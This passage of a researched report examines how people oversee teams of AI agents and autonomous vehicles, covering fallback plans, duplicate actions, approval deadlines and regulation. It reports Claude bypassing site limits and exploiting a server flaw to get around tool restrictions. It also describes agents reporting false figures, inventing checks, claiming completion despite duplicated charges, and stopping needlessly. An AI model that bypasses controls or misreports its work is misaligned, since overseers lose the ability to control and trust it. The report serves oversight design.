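In one job, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, but a missed case would be fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, so they had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would by itself cost $108,000, or $1,080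 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the remaining two. In a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or of the same team on a different job.

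Several changes to the team improved the results for sepsis. These are average gains over the ordinary team across the five models:

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all the agents | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15 points |
| One coding agent named as safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 points |
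| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Combining the lead with the document worked most reliably in both jobs, although with one model it only partly closed the gap in the news job. A similar arrangement, with an independent agent as ethics lead, also helped when teams wrote business proposals.

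The logs support the explanation. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and when they found a harm, they tried to fix it less often. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found a harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. This behaviour explained the gap much less clearly in the news job. An AI model labelled the behaviour in the logs. All the teams used Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

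A human overseer can name a safety lead with one instruction, whatever the size of the team. The overseer can then ask the lead for the results of its test of the complete program instead of asking eight agents about eight parts. But in these experiments the lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so it could miss the same mistakes they do. The overseer should still look at the test results directly when a mistake could hurt someone.

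### The missing measurement

These studies of software agents report how often people approve, interrupt or review. Those rates depend on the agents, the jobs and the company's rules as well as on what a person can manage. None of the studies varied the number of agents per person and measured how well people supervised them, whereas Olsen and Wood directly measured how many robots one person could keep active.

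An experiment could fill this gap by giving developers two, four or eight agents with similar jobs and planting the same kinds of errors in the agents' work. It would need to count the errors people caught as well as the work they finished, because output alone can make a large team look better than it is.

Suppose each agent makes ten changes a day, one change in 20 is faulty, and the overseer catches 90% of the faults with two agents but only 60% with six. Two agents would produce one faulty change a day, and the overseer would miss about one every ten days. Six agents would produce three a day, and the overseer would miss an average of 1.2 a day. Tripling the output would multiply the undetected faults by 12. A company can run a small test on its own staff by planting errors in the agents' work and adding agents until the share of planted errors the staff catch begins to fall.

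## What software agents should do when a signal is missing

An overseer can't answer one agent's question while reading another agent's work, so the agent that asked is left without approval. It may also lose a tool, a password or the AI model that runs it. It needs a fallback for each loss, but first it has to recognise that something is missing.

### How each loss appears

A software agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the ordinary program that passes messages between the model, its tools and people. The loss of a signal can look very different depending on the signal:

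| Signal | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Often no sign: the agent gets a garbled version of the job and carries it out |
| Human approval | The request stays open, with no error message |
| Tool result | A timeout, an error message or a believable wrong value |
| Credentials | The service refuses access, or returns only the records that need no login |
| Monitoring service | Usually no sign, because the agent's own work continues normally |
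| Underlying model | The agent can't respond at all, so only the harness receives the error |

Some of these losses appear in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In ten of those runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled description of the task or substituted a different one, so the team worked on the wrong question.

They also searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents led by a coordinator. In 26 of them, the AI provider's content filter blocked a call from the coordinator to its model, and the run ended. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a "final answer" that no agent had written. The collection's labels attributed 21 of these failures to an agent other than the coordinator. A harness that loses access to its model should save the work and report that the model is unavailable.

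### Errors and believable wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) deliberately broke the tools in 24 simulated jobs, such as booking travel and managing files. Six fairly old models, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, attempted the jobs.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Job ended as in a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
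| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool no longer available | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Believable wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents usually noticed an error message but often missed a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. In 39% of the trials with a wrong value, they used or reported it as if it were correct.

Two fault-free runs by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly changed the outcome. The measure covers what the agent changed but not what it told the user, so the result for wrong values doesn't rule out an agent leaving every file in order and still reporting a false figure.

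Instructing two of the models to check every result made no difference. Models that reasoned at length before answering noticed faults about nine percentage points less often than their ordinary versions. They changed their next action more often but did not recover more often. Ordinary code in the harness may be better at catching some wrong values, for instance by rejecting a fuel reading above the tank's capacity.

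Training can help agents recover from errors they can detect. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a 2025 project that trained agents on failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from about 24% to 90%.

### The available fallbacks

An agent that has noticed a missing signal can do seven things:

1. Retry with a limit. The agent waits 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and then gives up. This suits a brief network fault but not an expired password.
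2. Switch to another source. If the main database is down, the agent can read a copy, provided the copy is recent enough and the agent has permission to use it.
3. Continue only reversible work. The agent can edit a draft while it waits, but it can't send the draft to customers.
4. Save its state and wait. It records what it has done, what it was about to do and which signal is missing.
5. Undo to a checkpoint. The harness restores the files and the agent's memory to an earlier saved version.
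6. Hand over to a person. The agent describes the failure, lists what it has already changed and asks for a specific decision.
7. End the task. It reports the job as unfinished and leaves everything in a known condition.

What an agent should do first depends on which signal is missing. An agent that loses its credentials should go straight to a person, because looking for another way in would exceed its permission. If the monitoring service fails, the agent should save its work and wait, since nobody would see a harmful action.

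The retry limit should also count repeated calls to the same tool, not just identical calls. After a fault, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, but repeated exactly the same call three times in fewer than 2%. A limit on identical calls would therefore miss most of the repetition, although some of the altered calls may have been sensible corrections.

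### Why a repeated request can act twice

Suppose an agent charges a customer $40. The payment service takes the money, but the network loses the confirmation. The agent sees a timeout, tries again, and the customer pays $80.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to a missing confirmation, mainly using two small open models. The agents completed 83.5% of jobs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing in jobs they could normally do, they recovered in only 46.7% of trials. Agents that simply retried repeated the action in 53% of trials, and in every trial for five types of job with no protection against duplicates.

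Stronger models do better, but only when they can find out what happened. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave nine recent models jobs such as billing customers and releasing software, in simulated services that recorded every action. These are the results for the six strongest:

| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
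| The service acted but returned an error | 8% |
| The request was still in progress after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When a confirmation was lost, these models usually checked the records before resending the request. But a request still in progress isn't in the records yet, so the agent sends a second one and both go through.

Li proved that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose one request has vanished and another is only delayed. Until the delayed one takes effect, the agent sees a timeout and no charge on the account in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend the vanished request. It will also resend any request that is delayed for longer than the agent waits, and the customer will pay twice.

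Waiting helps if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking produced exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

An idempotency key is a better solution. The agent attaches a unique label to the charge, and the service stores the label with the result. If a request with the same label arrives again, the service returns the stored result without charging again. In Li's experiments, offering keys for every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second, so the harness should attach one key to each intended action and reuse it for every retry.

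A misleading check can be worse than no check. When agents couldn't look up the result, the strongest models usually asked the simulated operator, and 13% of actions were duplicated. About 30% were duplicated when agents could look it up, because they trusted records that didn't yet include the delayed request. Agents also reported the job as completed in 90% of runs with duplicated actions, so an overseer who read only the final report would have had no reason to investigate.

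### What undoing leaves behind

Sah and colleagues divide an agent's actions into those it can reverse, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. An agent can reverse a file edit by restoring the file and compensate for a payment by refunding it, but it can do neither for an email a customer has already read. A refund may not fully undo a payment, since the payment may have caused an overdraft fee. For this reason, Li counted a double charge as a duplicate even when it was refunded.

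Undoing work can also cause a new mistake. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint, pays a supplier and then returns to the checkpoint. Its memory no longer includes the payment, so it pays again. Wang and colleagues cite research that produced double payments in this way. The harness therefore needs a separate log of outside actions that isn't erased when the agent returns to a checkpoint. The harness should also base its idempotency keys on the step in the job, because the restored model may word the request differently.

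A checkpoint also doesn't help if the plan was already wrong when the harness saved the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues judged that a restored agent would have repeated the error in 56 of the 95 failed runs, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. Returning to an earlier state would have been enough in 35.

### Where errors enter long runs

The earlier finding that errors typically enter about 18% of the way through a failed run comes from that study, published in November 2026. The largest group of errors, 42%, were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a fact or a check it had never made. Some agents put placeholder text where an access key belonged, and the tool reported success. Agents misread or ignored results in 11%.

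An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agent made a new plan based on the same mistaken belief and got stuck again. Before retrying, an agent should therefore check both the failed step and the belief behind it.

Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have reached each error. Several could apply to the same run:

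| Control | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| Independent AI judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed before the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the files, website or database | 43% |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% |
| Record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Judging from logs, an AI model most often chose the record of sources as the most direct control, mainly because it could have kept invented facts out of the agent's memory. Nobody reran the jobs with the controls in place, so these judgements are untested. In 92 of the runs, the agents changed nothing in a shared or outside system, so the results provide little evidence about limiting damage to a live database.

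### A database change that nobody approves

Suppose an agent working for an online shop wants to delete a column of old addresses from the live orders database. It has tested its script on a copy. At 14:00 it sends the overseer this request:

"Request 418: delete the column old_address from the live orders database. The script passed its tests on a copy made at 13:40. Restoring the column from backup would take about 40 minutes. If nobody approves this by 18:00, the agent will leave the database unchanged and end the task."

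The agent then follows this list, whose times suit a change that can wait until the next day:

| Entry and action | Start | Conditions | End, and next entry | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wait, and do other work on the copy | 14:00 | The approval service confirms receipt within a minute; otherwise go to 2 | 14:15, then 2 | Full request to the overseer |
| 2. Resend through the team chat with the same request number | 14:15, or after a minute without a receipt | The chat works; otherwise go to 3 | 14:30, then 3 | Second request to the overseer, with the time of the first |
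| 3. Ask the deputy | 14:30, or as soon as the chat fails | The company has named a deputy; otherwise go to 4 | 15:00, then 4 | Full request to the deputy, with a copy to the overseer |
| 4. Save the work and pause | 15:00, or at once if monitoring or credentials fail | The agent can save its work; otherwise go to 5 | 18:00, then 5 | "Paused. Live database unchanged." |
| 5. Withdraw the request and end the task | 18:00, or at once after a refusal | None | Ends the task | "Unfinished. Live database unchanged," with the location of any saved script |

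The deadline is measured from the first request, so resending the request doesn't extend it. Another agent's agreement doesn't count as approval. The safest arrangement is for the approval to unlock the database for that one script, because the agent then can't make the change without approval, even by mistake.

If approval arrives at 16:30, the agent runs the script only after checking that the approval is for the same version and that nobody has changed the database's structure since the test. If either check fails, it tests again and sends a new request. An approval that arrives after 18:00 has no effect.

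The database could also stop responding during the approved change. The agent should then check whether the column is gone. If it is still there, the deletion may still be running, so the agent should hand over to a person instead of sending the command again. In one database task that Sah and colleagues tested, the database blocked any second attempt, so retrying without checking did no extra damage. Even so, the agents recovered in only 52% of the trials in which they could normally do the job.

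### Silence as refusal or consent

An agent following the list treats silence as refusal. It could instead make the change at 18:00 unless somebody objects. Which is better depends on how often the overseer would have said no and how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause.

Suppose the overseer would have approved 93% of requests, the rate at which users of Claude Code accept them. A delay until the next day costs $200, and a bad database change costs $50,000. The average cost of each unanswered request is then:

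silence as consent: 0.07 × $50,000 = $3,500

silence as refusal: 0.93 × $200 = $186

If the action were an edit to a draft web page, and a bad edit cost $100 to fix, consent would cost only $7 on average. At this approval rate, consent is cheaper whenever a mistake costs less than about 13 times what a delay costs.

The 93% figure may be too optimistic, because people may put off the requests they find hardest to judge. Treating silence as consent also removes the human check when the overseer is busiest, and an agent that sent a flood of requests would get most of them approved automatically.

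If agents treat silence as refusal and sit idle every night, their users may grant them broad permission in advance, and then nobody reviews even the dangerous actions. A company can avoid this by treating silence as consent for minor, reversible actions once it knows the request has reached the overseer. It should still treat silence as refusal for anything irreversible.

Waiting is sometimes dangerous, for instance when a disk will be full in an hour and the shop will then stop taking orders. The overseer can approve a limited response in advance, such as renting more storage up to a fixed price. The agent then has explicit permission to act and doesn't need to guess what the overseer's silence means.

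Li tested an operator who never answered. Ordinary agents duplicated actions in 26% of runs, compared with 28% when the operator did answer, so silence didn't make duplication more common. However, the agents were asking for help after something had already gone wrong, not for permission.

### Agents that work around the obstacle

An agent can also respond to a missing signal by finding an unauthorised route. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did this on real websites, during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got past a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around its web tool's limits.

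When a tool fails, switching to another source is a reasonable fallback only if the agent has permission to use it. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's scientific analysis tool, then found a flaw in a script and used it to run commands on the university's server.

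Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. These cases are examples, so they don't show how often Claude stops when it should. Anthropic restricted live internet access during its internal tests and is removing or fixing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around tool restrictions. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, but new workarounds may look different.

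Under Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for the company's own models, a model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that any violation would count as a failure. If models were trained on that principle, they would gain nothing by breaking a rule to finish a task.

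Nobody yet knows how well this would work. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reported that Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

### Agents that stop too readily

Under the draft, models should also weigh possible harm against the downside of refusing legitimate requests unnecessarily, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). An agent that stops whenever it is unsure may do no harm, but it may also get very little done.

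An agent that stops needlessly at 1% of its steps would finish only 37% of 100-step jobs without a needless stop (0.99¹⁰⁰). Ten such agents taking a combined 1,000 steps an hour would stop needlessly about ten times an hour. If each stop took the overseer three minutes to handle, these stops would take up half the overseer's time.

Real agents may raise false alarms much more often. Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the tool call under examination had worked. If they had stopped each time, they would have needlessly abandoned more than a quarter of those jobs. In Li's experiments, when a request had definitely not gone through, agents that carried on completed the task in 99% of runs and rarely duplicated anything. A rule to stop after every timeout would have lost most of that work.

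Intervening can also ruin a run that was going well. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compares runs from the same starting point with and without a given recovery step, to separate the runs the step rescues from those it disrupts. Wang and colleagues used the results to train a rule for when to intervene, and they report that it raised the success rate.

An agent can limit the disruption by stopping only the step that needs the missing signal. The agent in the database example can keep testing other changes on its copy while it waits. Where in the job an agent stops also matters. If it has charged a customer but not yet recorded the order, stopping at once means the customer has paid for goods that nobody will send. The agent should record the order first, just as a car should clear a railway crossing before it stops.

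## What rules require of overseers and fallbacks

Regulators can limit how many agents a company assigns to one person, require that somebody be able to intervene, set a deadline for responding, or specify what an agent must do when it loses a signal or nobody answers. Each kind of rule prevents only some failures.

### Limits on agents per person

Section 107.35 of the US federal aviation regulations bars a person from acting as pilot in command of "more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time", unless the FAA grants a waiver.

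Wing's waiver for 100 drones is unusually large. In September 2025 the FAA allowed a single pilot at the Las Vegas police department to oversee up to four Skydio X10 drones, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by Skydio. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026. The FAA then created a faster process for public safety agencies and approved 12 more, including the New York and San Francisco police.

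These approvals build on rules for flights at low altitude, typically below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft are rare. Applicants must also show how one pilot can supervise several drones without reducing safety. Skydio answers that its drones find their own routes and handle their own emergencies, and that the pilot can pause, lower or recall all of them with one click. The limit of four therefore applies to a particular system in particular airspace, and may not be safe for drones that need steering by hand.

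In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) describes them as performance-based rules that would replace case-by-case exemptions. The proposal sets no single ratio of people to drones, but the simpler of its two forms of approval limits fleet size, for example to 100 active drones for package delivery. This limits how many drones can be in fallback at once but doesn't set how many supervisors an operator needs.

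The final rule could change these terms. The White House's regulatory review office received it on 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the FAA's legal deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA had already missed its deadline for the proposed rule by almost a year.

Some Chinese cities set ratios for automated cars. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of AI models, lists the rules for Shanghai and Jiangmen. These are the limits alongside the American ones:

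| Rule | Most machines per person |
|---|---|
| US small drones, without a waiver | 1 |
| US police drones, with the new waivers | 4 |
| Wing's US waiver | 100 |
| Shanghai test and demonstration cars | 1, or up to 3 with approval |
| Jiangmen test and demonstration cars | 3 |

A fleet of 300 cars would need 100 people on duty at Jiangmen's ratio, but only seven at Waymo's reported ratio of 43 cars per assistant, so switching from one system to the other would greatly change a company's wage bill. The jobs differ somewhat, because a Chinese safety officer supervises particular cars, whereas Waymo's assistants wait for questions.

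### A person who can intervene

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at a school. It does not specify how many people must oversee a system. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is behaving abnormally, and override or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to stop the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state.

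Lawmakers have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products. The Act mostly leaves cars and drones to separate industry laws. Many software agents will also fall outside Article 14, because an agent that writes code or books travel isn't necessarily high-risk.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 suits agents poorly even where it applies. An emergency shutdown works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The first objection is weaker when a person can trigger the shutdown, since they can act in a situation nobody foresaw. They still have to notice the problem in time, though, which is difficult with many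 agents working at once. The second objection is harder to answer, because a person can't reverse an irreversible action either, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the duties of the company that supplies a system and those of the company that uses it. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it. The company using it must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, but the Act doesn't clearly require it to implement all of the supplier's oversight measures. A company could therefore assign one well-trained employee with a stop button to oversee fifty agents, and a regulator would have to judge whether that oversight was effective.

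Article 14 sets a specific number of overseers only for systems that identify people from a distance by their face or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The article doesn't limit how many matches those two people handle in a day.

Germany's Road Traffic Act defines the overseer's job in more detail. Every driverless car operating in an approved area needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the car and approve manoeuvres for it. When the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops, proposes manoeuvres and sends the data needed to judge them. It must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger someone. If the car puts itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately. The law sets no maximum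 number of cars per supervisor, but this duty limits the number in practice, because one supervisor can't speak to the passengers in thirty cars at once if they all stop together.

California requires a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator, and the company must monitor that link continuously. Chongqing, China, goes further and provides for a safety officer to take over a car through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Such a takeover could free a stuck car quickly, but only while the platform is working.

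### Deadlines for responding

A duty to be able to intervene doesn't guarantee that anyone will do so in time, a problem California partly addresses with deadlines. The state's 2026 Department of Motor Vehicles regulations require robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Under a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, officials can also send a company an electronic boundary around an emergency, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

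Both rules address a failure during the San Francisco blackout, when a city employee waited 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. Inspectors can check compliance using telephone records and message logs. But a company could answer every official within 30 seconds and still leave its cars waiting 15 minutes for advice. A deadline for responding to the cars' requests would close that gap. The California Public Utilities Commission could consider such a deadline in the rulemaking on robotaxi services it opened in August 2025.

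Shanghai's rules, in effect since 30 October 2026, require a company to send staff within 15 minutes when one of its driverless test or demonstration cars can't move. If the deadline covers only sending the staff, passengers may wait much longer for them to arrive. The rule is also much harder to meet when a hundred cars stop together, as they did in Wuhan, because the company would need enough crews ready to leave at the same time.

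The United States has no national safety standard for automated driving, so these questions fall largely to the states. After his inquiry into remote assistance, Senator Markey called for a federal investigation and for legislation on remote operators. The industry has written its own voluntary guidance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how companies should train, qualify and assess their remote assistants. Good training should reduce mistakes such as the wrong advice about a school bus, but it can't make up for having too few assistants during a surge.

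### Required behaviour when a signal is lost

Germany has one of the clearest rules on lost links. If a self-driving car loses its radio connection to the technical supervisor, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which the law defines as stopping in the safest possible place and switching on the hazard lights. A tester can check compliance by cutting the connection on a test track.

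The rule works well for one car with a faulty radio. But in a network failure, it would send every affected car to the side of the road at once, even those that could have finished their trips safely, and the safest places to stop might fill up. A more flexible rule could let a car continue to its destination on roads it can handle alone, provided it parks there and accepts no more passengers.

China's new national standard, GB 44721-2026, appears to allow more choice. The government issued it on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is the country's first mandatory standard specifically for automated driving at levels 3 and 4, and it covers cars and lorries. According to 凤凰网, the draft completed in June requires a car's onboard system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Internet Info Agency's *China Unveils First Mandatory National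 Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that a level 4 car must manage risks without depending on remote assistance to drive. The published standard also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode.

The draft gave already approved car models until 1 August 2028 to comply. If the final standard keeps that date, cars that depend heavily on a cloud connection could stay on the road for a year after the standard takes effect.

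The word "reasonable" is open to interpretation, for example on whether a car may stop in a traffic lane, as cars did in Wuhan. An earlier draft was more specific about cars with a person at the wheel. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), which is based on an AI translation, reports that if the person fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and stop where it doesn't obstruct traffic. This is close to the minimum standard Bryant Walker Smith proposed for safe stops. But the draft had far more detailed requirements for level 3 cars than for level 4 cars, which have nobody at the wheel to correct a poor choice.

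China's draft rules for parking are simpler. The Chinese technology site Yesky reports that a car must stop immediately if it loses its wireless link while its driver is parking it by phone from outside. An abrupt stop in a car park is unlikely to cause much harm, because the driver must normally be within 10 metres and the car can go no faster than 10 kilometres per hour.

Part 108, as proposed, would require drones to monitor their control signals and have a set response to losing them. This would make the fallback part of the drone's design instead of a condition in each waiver. Drones from different companies might still respond differently. The voluntary standard DO-400 tries to make responses consistent for larger aircraft.

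The EU's AI Act has a broader and looser requirement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which can include "backup or fail-safe plans". Since the Act uses "may", a provider doesn't have to write a ranked fallback list if it can make the system resilient in another way. Article 15 will apply from the same dates as Article 14.

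### Weapons

The central requirement in US weapons policy, set out in the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Depending on the weapon, the judgement could mean choosing a target, or deciding where and for how long the weapon may search for targets by itself.

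The original directive, from 2012, addressed lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, meaning weapons that attack only targets a person has selected. If such a weapon lost its link or the link became unreliable, it was not to select and attack new targets. A missile already flying towards an approved target could continue but could not choose a different one.

The 2023 version also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator, so if the link is down, it must end the attack. This gives commanders a strong reason to set the limits carefully beforehand. If they allow a drone to search a large area for several hours, it can stay within its limits long after the situation on the ground has changed.

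No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement.

### Fixed ratios or performance tests

The best argument for a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting the cars on the road and the people on shift. The check doesn't depend on the quality of the company's software or on data the company could withhold. This is an advantage because none of the seven companies that Markey questioned would disclose how often people help their cars.

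A low ratio of cars to assistants also leaves spare capacity for emergencies. In the earlier blackout example, an assistant with 40 cars would soon be overwhelmed, but one with three would be busy less than 30% of the time.

The main objection is that a ratio treats very different cars alike. Suppose one company's cars each need 30 seconds of help an hour and another's need ten minutes. With three cars each, an overseer at the first company is busy 2.5% of the time, and one at the second is busy half the time. Under the rule, the first company gets no credit for its better cars and has no reason to improve them. Its overseers will also be idle for nearly the whole shift, which makes it harder to stay alert.

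A performance rule instead specifies the result. China's standard requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. To check this, regulators review the company's ability to manage safety, audit its written safety case, and have a third party test the car in simulation, on a track and on roads, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

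Such a rule can fit any design, but it is harder to audit. Sidley found the spring draft full of words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", with few measurable limits. In China, the authorities must approve a new model before it goes on sale, so vague wording gives them a lot of discretion. US law requires car safety standards to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know in advance what counts as passing. The US regulator has said it wants "truly objective performance requirements" for automated cars too, but has not yet written them.

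Even a precise test of one car can miss a problem with the fleet. Each car in Wuhan might have passed a lost-connection test that checked only whether it stopped without hitting anything. A test of one Waymo car at a dark junction would also have missed the surge in requests that slowed responses in San Francisco.

The two approaches work better together than alone. A regulator can start a new service at a low ratio, then raise the limit when the company shows that its overseers have time to spare during a surge. Shanghai's rule is similar, with a company starting at one car per person and needing approval for more. The FAA's waivers are also similar, but they tie the number to a particular aircraft and type of flight. The approval should lapse after any change that affects the overseer's workload, such as a major software update or a move to a busier district.

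### Testing a fleet in a simulated emergency

A regulator could test how a fleet copes with an emergency by simulating one for the whole service. The company's real assistants would work a normal shift at their own screens, but the requests would come from simulated cars running the company's current software. The regulator would choose the emergency and start it without warning.

One test could be to turn off the traffic lights across a third of the city. The regulator would record the average and slowest response times, how many cars stopped in traffic lanes and for how long, and when the company suspended service. Testers posing as firefighters could call the hotline at the same time, because officials and cars competed for the attention of Waymo's staff during the real blackout.

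Another test could cut the cars' connection to the cloud. The regulator would count how many cars reached a suitable stopping place by themselves, and for how many that place was already occupied by other cars from the same fleet. The company would also have to show how many crews it could send to the cars that remained in traffic.

Suppose the pass mark for the first test is that 95% of requests get an answer within a minute. In the blackout example, a company with 40 cars per assistant would fail within a few minutes, because the wait for each answer would grow to about 14.5 minutes. It could pass by hiring more people, by improving the software so that the cars sent fewer requests, or by suspending service sooner. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which was best, but it should limit how much of the fleet a company can suspend and still pass. Otherwise, a company could pass by abandoning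 its passengers at the first sign of trouble.

The result would depend on how realistic the simulation was. If the simulated cars met only orderly traffic at dark junctions, they would send fewer requests than real cars do. The regulator could check this by replaying the requests from an actual emergency and comparing the simulated waits with those the company recorded. Companies would have to hand over their request logs, which they have so far resisted doing. The regulator could require the logs as a condition of the permit and keep them confidential while publishing the test results.

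A pass should apply only to the fleet size the company tested. Passing with 800 cars and 20 assistants would show little about how 2,000 cars and 50 assistants would perform, even though the ratio is the same, because the larger fleet might share a single cloud service or compete for the same parking places. The company would need to pass another test before expanding that far.
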